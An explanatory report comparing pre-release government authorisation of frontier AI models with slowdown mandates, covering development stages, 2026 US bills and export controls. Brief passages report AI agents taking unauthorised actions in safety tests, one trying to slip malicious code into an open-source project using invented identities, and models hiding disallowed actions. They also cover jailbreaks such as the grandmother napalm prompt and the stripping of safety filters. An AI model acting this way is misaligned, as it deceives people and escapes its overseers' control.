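# Government authorisation of frontier AI models before release, compared with slowdown mandates, and the reach of national and international authority

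## How a frontier AI model gets from training to the public

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. A small number of companies, called developers, train such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Until 2026, American and British developers decided for themselves when people outside the company could use their models.

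Two kinds of rule would take some of that decision away from developers. Under pre-release authorisation, a developer may not release a covered model (one above some threshold of computing power, capability or company size) until an authority with power to refuse has cleared it. A slowdown mandate is broader because it limits how fast AI capabilities may grow, inside companies as well as on the market. Whether authorisation is enough depends partly on what a model can already do, and for whom, before its developer asks permission to release it.

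### From training run to product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, lists six stages of development, from data collection to monitoring after release, though in practice they overlap. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to a few outside partners in 2026, is a convenient example because its system card, the document in which a developer explains how it trained and tested a model, covers most of the process.

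The first stage is pre-training, in which the developer's computers process an immense body of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model has picked up broad patterns of language and fact. The run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a raw "base model" that only the developer's own researchers can use. Pre-training is the easiest part of the company's internal work for a government to notice, because so much hardware is hard to hide and some developers rent it from other firms, which keep their own records. A government could require developers to notify it of any run above a set amount of computing, or forbid such a run without a licence.

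Further training, called post-training, makes the base model useful. The developer shows it worked examples and rewards good answers, alternating between training and testing until the model meets its specifications. Anthropic saved "snapshots" of Mythos Preview during this stage and kept a "helpful only" version with no safeguards. Access is still limited to staff and contractors. Post-training takes less computing but more human labour than pre-training, so outsiders have less to observe. Yet much of the recent gain in ability has come from teaching models to reason step by step at this stage. A rule based only on the size of the pre-training run would miss that gain. Inspectors inside the company, or a duty to report test results during training, would catch more of it.

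Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its own staff on 24 February 2026, before the final version existed. It first spent 24 hours reviewing whether the model behaved as intended. The company had never held such a review before internal use, and did so this time because it worried that the model might damage internal systems. Governments have the least visibility at this stage. Outsiders know little about how developers safeguard and evaluate their most advanced models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies internally deployed systems as the worst case. A rule that covers only release would not apply to internal use, but lawmakers could also require developers to report such use, or could forbid it beyond testing.

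Meanwhile, safety testers try to establish what the model could do if misused and whether it behaves as its developer wants. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran automated tests and trials of how much the model helps people with dangerous tasks, and hired experts to attack it. It also gave outside groups, including government organisations, access to the model to test for risks from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control. A company official then made the final judgement of risk. Because the model scored at or near the maximum on many of the most objective tests, that judgement relied on noisy trend lines and staff impressions. A public authority would have faced the same problem with the same evidence.

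Two government bodies do this kind of testing by agreement with developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has $10 million a year. Britain's AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside a government department, has £66 million a year and also tests leading models before release, though the testing was still voluntary in August, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

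A limited preview gives selected outsiders access to the model. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners, for defensive cybersecurity, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. A limited preview already counts as a release, since people outside the company are using the model. An authority could insist on approving the partners, or keep a model at this stage until the flaws it can find have been fixed.

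Mythos Preview did not reach general release, so ChatGPT serves as the example here. For general release, a developer usually builds the model into a larger system. ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. Anyone with an account can then use the system, and other companies can build products on it. Use can grow very fast, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users in under two months (Anderljung and Korinek 2024, *Frontier AI Regulation*). After release, the government can study the model as any customer can. It could have forbidden the launch. It may still be able to order a withdrawal, but by then people and businesses depend on the product.

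A model can keep changing after its release. Developers retrain it and connect it to new tools, and users discover abilities that no tester found. Anderljung and Korinek give the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Researchers had wide access to it for nine months before anyone showed that asking it to think step by step made it better at solving problems. An authority that had cleared GPT-3 at launch would have cleared a weaker tool than the one in use a year later. The authority could require new tests after a major change, but it would have to define which changes are major.

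### Hosted access and open weights

How a developer releases a model matters as much as when. With hosted access, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and users send requests over the internet and receive only the model's answers. The developer can therefore close an account, tighten a filter, swap in another version or switch the model off for everybody, so a government that wants the model withdrawn has to order only one company to do it.

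An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download. Each copy runs on its owner's hardware, with no link back to the developer, so deleting the original or releasing a safer version does not change existing copies. Owners can also retrain their copies. According to Anderljung and Korinek, one group of researchers stripped the safety filters from an open model of Meta's for less than $200. When the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026, CAISI assessed it, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, but nobody could have recalled the downloaded copies, whatever the assessment found.

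The difference between hosted and open models is partly one of degree. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them in February 2023. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites. Hosted models can be partly copied through their answers. Stanford researchers used sample outputs from an OpenAI model to train LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT for under $600, although later work suggests that such imitations fall short of the original. Governments can also exert some control over the use of open models, because a frontier model seldom runs on a home computer. Most users need rented hardware, and a government can regulate the firms that rent it out.

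Open release has benefits, as Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge. It makes AI cheaper and lets academics study large models that they could not afford to build. But an authority that clears an open-weight model cannot correct a mistake afterwards, as it could with a hosted model.

### Three ways a model can do harm

The most familiar danger is misuse by outsiders, such as using the model to break into a bank or make a weapon. This can first happen when an outside tester or preview partner gets access to the model, and it becomes a widespread problem only at general release. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users find ways round the training. Anderljung and Korinek recount how, in April 2023, a user got ChatGPT to explain how to make napalm by asking it to play the user's late grandmother telling a bedtime story. Developers also can't always tell good use from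 bad, because the ability to find a software flaw is equally useful to someone repairing it and someone exploiting it. Pre-release authorisation comes early enough to prevent most harm of this kind.

Thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as they are worth stealing, which may be before pre-training has finished. Anderljung and colleagues noted that thieves need not wait for deployment. Whoever copies the weights has, in effect, an open-weight model, possibly one that does not yet have safeguards. If an authority refuses to clear a model, its weights stay on the developer's servers and are no safer than before. Only security rules that apply during development address this risk.

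A model may also act against its developer's intentions. This becomes possible once the model can take actions, such as running code or using a network, which happens during training and testing, well before release. Anthropic has observed rare cases of its models doing things it had clearly disallowed and, even more rarely, seeming to hide them. Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour emerged only during monitored internal use, after the 24-hour review, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

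Safety tests can also go wrong in this way. In July 2026 the UK institute ran 122 cyber tests on agents, which are models equipped to pursue a goal with software tools, and agents took unauthorised actions in ten of them. eWEEK reported that one agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented false identities to win over a maintainer. The attempt failed. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off some protections, so the rate is weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use. But the tests show that a model can act on outside systems while officials are still deciding whether it is safe to release.

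### The licensing idea, 2023 to 2024

The proposal to license frontier models predates the models now in question. In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues, two dozen authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, argued that self-regulation would probably not be enough. They wanted safety standards, a way for governments to see how models were being developed, and some means of enforcement. One option was to require a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, similar to drug approval, where a company may sell a medicine only after proper testing.

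*Frontier AI Regulation* argued that a deployment licence would probably not be enough by itself. Thieves could take a model before deployment, companies were already using models internally, and a developer might never release a model and instead sell inventions made with it. The paper therefore also considered licences for development, and cited precedents. Builders of experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate even to test them, and laboratories must register before they handle certain dangerous germs and toxins. But the paper also warned that licensing the systems of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk, and that a badly designed regime could lock in poor standards or entrench the largest firms. In a summary of the paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager left open whether licensing was yet warranted or feasible.

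In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any model had used until then. This reporting requirement gave the government no power to refuse a release. Anderljung and Korinek pointed out that it was unclear what the government could do if the Commerce Department learned that a company was about to deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. They suggested that developers of the riskiest systems should have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use. A regulator would then probe the safety case. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

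California came closer to a binding rule. Senate Bill 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut down every copy under its control. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable disaster. The developer would have judged that risk, and the state's attorney general could have sued, but the bill was not a licensing law because no official had to approve a model first. In the same month, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first voluntary testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing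 Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* traces those agreements forward to 2026.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. Anderljung and Korinek, who supported licensing, had already conceded part of this in January 2024, when they wrote that computing power is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves only a proxy for its risk.

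## What pre-release authorisation is

Pre-release authorisation requires a developer to obtain approval before releasing a model, a requirement that California's vetoed bill lacked. A rule counts as pre-release authorisation if the developer needs a decision before release, the decision-maker can refuse, and it is illegal to release the model after a refusal or while still waiting for an answer.

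Suppose government testers discover, a week before launch, that a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. If the developer doesn't need a decision before launch, the warning may come after millions of people have the model. If the testers can't refuse, the company can read their report and launch anyway. If the lack of a decision doesn't block release, the company can launch while the testers are still writing. A private inspector could make the decision instead of a government department, provided the law makes the inspector's refusal binding.

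### Policies that look similar

Notification requires a developer to tell the government about a model but leaves the developer free to proceed. President Biden's 2023 order took this approach, and the most developed bill now before Congress, the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), contains a similar duty. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July. A developer would have to publish a report on each new frontier model, including its assessments of catastrophic risk, "before, or concurrently with" releasing the model, with no wait required between the two.

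Published safety plans go a little further. Under the same bill, large developers would have to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and the government could seek penalties of up to $1 million a day from a company that broke its plan. The company would still review its own test results and decide for itself whether to release the model.

Under voluntary testing, officials examine the model before release, but the developer can decline. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) objects that companies could leave the current arrangement with CAISI at any time.

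A government can also license the company rather than its individual products, much as a bank needs a charter but not permission for each new savings account. The FRONTIER Act includes something like a company licence. A large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without filing an annual statement and paying a fee. But the statement lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives no official the power to reject it. The penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day, which is very little for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI.

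Approval of training runs comes before release authorisation and determines whether a company may train a model at all. In a recall, the government orders a company to withdraw a model that people are already using. The US government did roughly this in June 2026, when an export-control directive cut off access to Anthropic's model Fable 5. A legislature can combine any of these policies with authorisation, and most serious proposals combine several.

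### Choices for the drafter

Congress has built authorisation systems before. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new medicines, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors. These are better guides to the choices an AI law would involve than cars, which Sexton also lists. Cars are a poor precedent because American carmakers certify for themselves that a vehicle meets federal safety standards, and the safety regulator relies on recalls.

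An authorisation law has to specify which models it covers. Drug law applies to every new medicine and aviation law to every new airliner design, however small the maker. AI proposals instead try to exempt most of the industry. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as Biden's order, and adds duties as the developer grows. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion. The Commerce Department could raise all these thresholds but not lower them, so equally dangerous models could escape the law if better training methods let companies build them with less computing. Sexton would define covered models by capability as well as by the amount of training. That fits the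 risk better, but someone would have to test a model's capabilities to find out whether the law covers it.

The drafter must also specify what the developer files. A drug company submits controlled trials on patients, an aircraft maker submits engineering analyses and flight tests, and a reactor's owner submits a long study of how the plant would behave in an accident. Regulators mostly check this work rather than repeat it. An AI authority could also run its own tests, because the developer can give it access to the model. But these tests are immature. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the building of better AI. Drug trials are also narrower. They test one medicine for one condition, whereas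 people will use a general-purpose model for things nobody listed in the application.

Someone then has to judge the evidence against a standard. At the FDA, staff reviewers decide whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the intended use. The FAA has detailed engineering codes, such as for the load a wing must bear, and delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees. This saves public money, but after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, investigators criticised how much of the certification work Boeing's staff had done. The NRC's test is whether there is reasonable assurance of adequate protection for the public, and decades of rules and rulings have established what that means.

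AI has no engineering codes yet, so an authority would have to rely on judgement, as the FDA does. Under the FRONTIER Act's benchmark for auditors, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which also resembles the drug standard. Nobody has a good method for weighing, for example, faster medical research against a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a man-made epidemic, and the bill does not provide one.

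Who bears the burden of proof may matter more than how the standard is worded. For drugs, aircraft and reactors, the applicant has to show that the product is safe enough, so ambiguous evidence keeps it off the market. If the government had to show that the product was unsafe, the same evidence would let it through. Evidence about frontier models will often be ambiguous, as it was for Mythos Preview. An authority reviewing Anthropic's test results could reasonably have concluded that they proved the model neither safe nor dangerous, and its decision would then have depended on who bore the burden of proof.

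Authorisation schemes differ in what happens when the agency misses its deadline. US drug law gives the FDA 180 days to act on an application, which the agency and the company can agree to extend, but a missed deadline does not approve the drug. A company that wants to test a new drug on people, however, files its plan and may begin after 30 days unless the FDA orders a hold. This looser rule is sensible for trials because they expose far fewer people, and doctors watch those people closely. A waiting period like this still counts as authorisation, since starting early is illegal and a timely refusal is binding. But it is a weaker form, because an overworked agency can approve things by accident.

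An authority can also approve a product with conditions. The FDA can limit a risky drug to certified hospitals or order further studies. The FAA sets operating limits for aircraft, and reactor licences set them for nuclear plants. For a frontier model, the conditions might be hosted access only, identity checks for anyone using its hacking abilities, or a restricted customer list until software makers have fixed the flaws the model can find. Without such options, officials would have to choose between refusing a useful model and allowing its unrestricted release.

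A developer also needs a way to appeal a refusal. A drug company can ask for a hearing at the FDA and then go to a federal appeals court, where judges usually defer to the agency on the science if it has explained its decision. A law could instead require the judge to weigh all the evidence afresh. Agency staff will usually understand the technology better than a judge, but a president can pressure them more easily. The Constitution limits refusals under either arrangement.

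Updates are harder to regulate for AI than for the older industries, because developers change their models so often. The FDA sorts changes to a drug by importance. A company must wait for approval of a major change, give notice of a moderate one and list minor ones in an annual report. A reactor's owner may alter the plant without the regulator's approval unless the change raises the risk of an accident by more than a minimal amount. The FAA can treat a new version of an aircraft as an amendment to an old design, as it did with the 737 MAX, a variant of a plane from the 1960s. The MAX's fatal fault was in new flight-control software, which shows that a change approved as an amendment can still introduce serious risks.

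### The American proposals

Three of the main proposals of 2026 do not meet the definition, although their supporters and critics often discuss them as if they were licensing. They are the FRONTIER Act, a blueprint that OpenAI published in June, and a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Khan reproduces the OpenAI blueprint and criticises it line by line. Politico obtained the Anthropic draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. Sexton's memo for Third Way does meet the definition, but it is only an outline.

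| Proposal | Must the developer wait? | Who could stop a release? | What happens if nobody acts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Way memo | Yes, for a safety review | CAISI or a licensed private verifier | The memo does not specify |
| OpenAI blueprint | Yes, for an evaluation, until a deadline | Nobody | The developer may release |
| FRONTIER Act | No | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | The developer may release |
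| Anthropic draft | No | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The developer may release |

Sexton wants an independent evaluation of whether a model is safe to release, and a model that fails would stay off the market. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first. Decisions to block or release would be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible, and officials with classified information would take part. The memo does not specify who bears the burden of proof or how long a review may take. Sexton writes that the aim is not to give the government "a standing veto", which is hard to reconcile with one of the memo's two proposed routes, in which CAISI itself would decide. Sexton believes the White House already has such a veto in practice and uses it unpredictably, so a legal procedure would restrain the government as well as the companies.

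OpenAI's blueprint comes close to authorisation but gives CAISI no power to block a release. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards, and the developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release without penalty. Khan calls this "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement" (a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses). Publicity and the threat of lawsuits might be enough to discipline developers over ordinary harms, but, as Khan argues, liability does not undo a catastrophe. Khan also notes that the requirement would constrain developers least when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a limited extension of the deadline instead of automatic permission to release. Even with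 that change, the scheme would not amount to authorisation unless CAISI could refuse a release.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft is nearly 300 pages long, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. LawAI, a legal research group, says the two sponsors meant it to attract comments, not to become law as it stood. Both texts rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private auditors that the government licenses and AI companies hire.

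Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license an IVO after checking its methods, staff and independence from the industry. Each very large developer would have to retain an IVO and give it access to its records, systems and personnel. At least every six months, the IVO would report to the government and the company at the same time on whether the company's safeguards were adequate, covering internal use as well as released models. The company would have 14 days to describe how it would correct any faults, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether the plan was good enough. None of these steps depends on a model's release. A company could receive a report in January that found no faults, release a much stronger model in March and receive its next report in July, unless the IVO or the Under Secretary saw reason to act sooner.

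Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill as the start of a competitive market in verifiers. Sexton accepts that private auditors might work faster than an agency and shield decisions from the White House, but worries that they could become rubber stamps because the companies pay them. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored the warning. But an IVO would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing its licence would be the main penalty it faced. Khan questions whether private auditors are needed. Governments usually turn to them when there are too many products for officials to inspect, and there are only about five frontier developers.

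The Secretary of Commerce holds the power to stop a model. If an IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The bill defines this as a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Once notified, the Secretary can issue a provisional order suspending the model's release, its internal use or even its development, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. The order lasts no more than 45 days. If the company asks for a hearing, the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order needs written findings and expires after 90 days, although the Secretary can renew it on fresh findings. Except for constitutional claims, the company can't challenge the order in court until it is final, and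 the judge may overturn it only if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Violations can cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones can lead to prison.

That is a strong power, and the Secretary could use it before a launch, but a model can be released by default unless the Secretary intervenes. Sexton criticises both Obernolte–Trahan texts for not requiring anybody to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it.

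The bill would also make authorisation harder to introduce elsewhere. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders. States could not impose new requirements for outside approval before release if the purpose was to reduce catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names recent laws in California, New York and Illinois as the target of these limits on states. The bill also does little to establish the new federal office, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues. It mentions the Under Secretary's post only in a single definition and appropriates no money for the work.

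Anthropic's draft sets a similar threshold of harm but gives the government less power. According to Politico, the danger must be imminent and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and inspect developers periodically. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and the evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the department would then have to petition a federal court for a blocking order and make its own detailed case. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how the order might harm the developer, its users and the public.

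Hashim cites Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who objects that the draft contains no matching instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could also certify themselves, so developers might shop for the cheapest and least demanding one. Hashim is critical of the draft overall but considers its provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act. There is also a case for involving a judge, since four months earlier officials had cut off Anthropic's Fable 5 without, in Sexton's account, any systematic evaluation. A court would make such an order harder to issue, but it would also slow down a well-founded one.

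The draft is narrower than what Anthropic seemed to propose in June. Khan describes the company's June framework as a testing regime modelled on the FAA, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed. An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the bill represents the framework's proposals, but the draft's threshold is an imminent threat to more than 50 people, which is very different from failing a test. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company has since promised changes. Its head of federal affairs conceded that the language on overriding state laws was "not precise enough".

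None of these proposals is law, and only the FRONTIER Act is a bill before Congress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In August one Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). *No AI regulation until next year* (Mark, 2026) reported on 16 September that the committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, would not commit to a date and said the vote might not come until next year. If the vote is delayed until then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill, because unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends in January. Obernolte's separate, more modest bill to give CAISI a basis in law has moved faster. The House Science Committee advanced it in June, according to Roll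 Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that by mid-September no AI bill that had cleared a committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

### Three hard cases

A law that met all three conditions would still need to define "release" and "model", and developers would have good reason to look for gaps in those definitions. The FRONTIER Act is a useful example because its drafters had to settle some of the same questions for their reporting rules.

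Under the bill, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A preview for 20 banks that run the model on their own code to find security flaws therefore counts as deployment, but a preview for 20 security firms that attack the model to find its weaknesses falls under the exception. Partners often both use and evaluate a model, and a developer that wanted to avoid review could call its first customers testers.

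An authorisation law should treat such a preview as a release, but without requiring a full review. The rule for drug trials would work well. The developer would file its partner list and security measures, and could begin after a short wait unless the authority objected. The authority would have to limit how many could take part, or the preview could grow into an unapproved general release. The FRONTIER Act makes a smaller allowance for secrecy, letting a developer delay publishing its report on a confidential deployment if it sends the report to the government by the time the deployment begins.

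Small updates are more troublesome. If every change needs approval, a developer may put off repairing a safety filter to avoid another review. But if updates need no approval, a company can win approval for a weak model and then improve it into a dangerous one. The bill's reporting duty applies to a "substantial modification", defined as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This is close to circular, because someone has to assess the change to know whether it needs an assessment. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write better criteria. The definition also focuses on deployment, with examples such as a new feature, so it is unclear whether it covers retraining that makes a model much better at hacking while the product looks the same.

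One way round this is to copy the rules for medical devices. Since 2022 the FDA has had authority to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, and makers of AI-based devices use such plans to update their software. An AI developer could likewise agree limits in advance, such as a maximum score for the model on specified cyber and biology tests. Only updates that exceeded the limits would need a new decision. This would work only for dangers that somebody has thought to measure. It would also miss improvements that users discover without any update, as happened when people learned to make GPT-3 reason step by step.

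The FRONTIER Act lists the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification, and an authorisation law should do the same, even when the developer already hosts that model. Approval of the hosted version would have relied on filters, account bans and the developer's ability to shut the model down, none of which would carry over to downloaded copies. The developer would therefore need a separate decision on releasing the weights, based on what the model can do after a hostile user has retrained it.

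An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would not reach every copy either. It would cover modified versions of the model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them. It would not bind a stranger who had downloaded the weights and worked alone.

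## How the US government came to control model releases in 2026

Congress had passed none of these proposals by the summer of 2026, but the government was already influencing when some frontier models reached the public. President Trump had entered office promising to keep government out of the AI industry's way. By June his administration was intervening company by company without clear rules, a pattern an Axios headline called *Trump's shadow AI policy*.

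### From Mythos to an executive order

The change began on 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its hacking abilities. Anthropic itself chose the model's outside partners through a programme called Project Glasswing.

In May Kevin Hassett, one of the president's economic advisers, compared government review of AI models with the FDA's approval of new drugs. A rule modelled on drug approval would have been authorisation in the full sense. The same month, Google, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in agreeing to let CAISI test their models before release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, thought such agreements meant the government did not need coercive powers, and feared that officials with those powers would hold models back to extract political concessions.

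The White House drafted an executive order, which Trump was due to sign on 21 May. He backed out hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, his former AI czar, had raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR. The order he signed on 2 June was much the same, but it shortened the time the government could have with a new model before other outsiders got it. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order allows up to 30. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had got his way on timing but lost the larger dispute. Companies still had reason to fear that a voluntary system would become mandatory.

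### What the order provides

Much of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns defence against AI-assisted hacking. It directed agencies to harden their own networks, set up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the repair of software flaws, and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including frontier models. Section 3, on the release of new models, gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test and a voluntary framework.

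The test measures a model's ability to hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Biological weapons and loss of control play no part in that decision. The order sets no safety standard for covered models, so a high score does not mean that a model is too dangerous to release.

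Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the first outside users. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner. The access period ends when a limited preview begins, although news reports, including SecurityWeek's, have often described it as a review before public release. A developer that followed the order to the letter could give officials a model on 1 September, start a preview with 20 banks on 1 October and sell the model to everybody on 2 October. Because 30 days is a maximum, officials could also have much less time.

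Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. In July a White House official cited the order as evidence that companies need no permission, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) summarised it as barring mandatory licensing. But the text only prevents agencies from citing section 3 as their authority for a licensing scheme. Section 5 expressly preserves any powers they have under other laws. It also rules out using the order as grounds to sue the government, so a developer could not take a breach of section 3(c) to court. In any case, as Just Security pointed out, Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing system by executive order without a statute authorising it.

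### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and other outside groups had together spent thousands of hours attacking the models before launch. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour.

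Three days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls that required Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. If those results are right, any hacking ability that the directive kept from foreigners was available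 to them elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but others could check its results by rerunning the tests.

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic worked with officials on a new automated filter. The filter blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day, after almost three weeks off the market. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the testers.

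Officials had tested the model before its launch, but the government still forced it off the market three days afterwards, so cooperating gave Anthropic no assurance that it could keep selling what it released. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal think tank, described the ban as chaotic and possibly a preview of how the administration would regulate AI. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the administration, and the Defense Department had been trying since February to designate the company a "supply chain risk". This made it harder for outsiders to tell whether the June directive was purely a security decision.

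### The GPT-5.6 delay

Within two weeks, the government turned to OpenAI. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to hold back a model before launch. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials would approve access customer by customer.

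The request may have been firmer than that word suggests. Unnamed sources said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telephoned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and warned him against a public release without prior approval. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* relays this account and a memo in which Altman told staff he hoped for a general release within a couple of weeks.

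OpenAI complied, opening GPT-5.6 to around 20 government-approved organisations on 26 June (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*). Altman publicly called this "bad news", because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. OpenAI nonetheless described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's (Fortune, 2026). It also said that it did not want this kind of process to "become the long-term default" (quoted in RANE, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). It presented the restriction as a short-term step while the government developed a repeatable process for later models (Combs, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, 2026).

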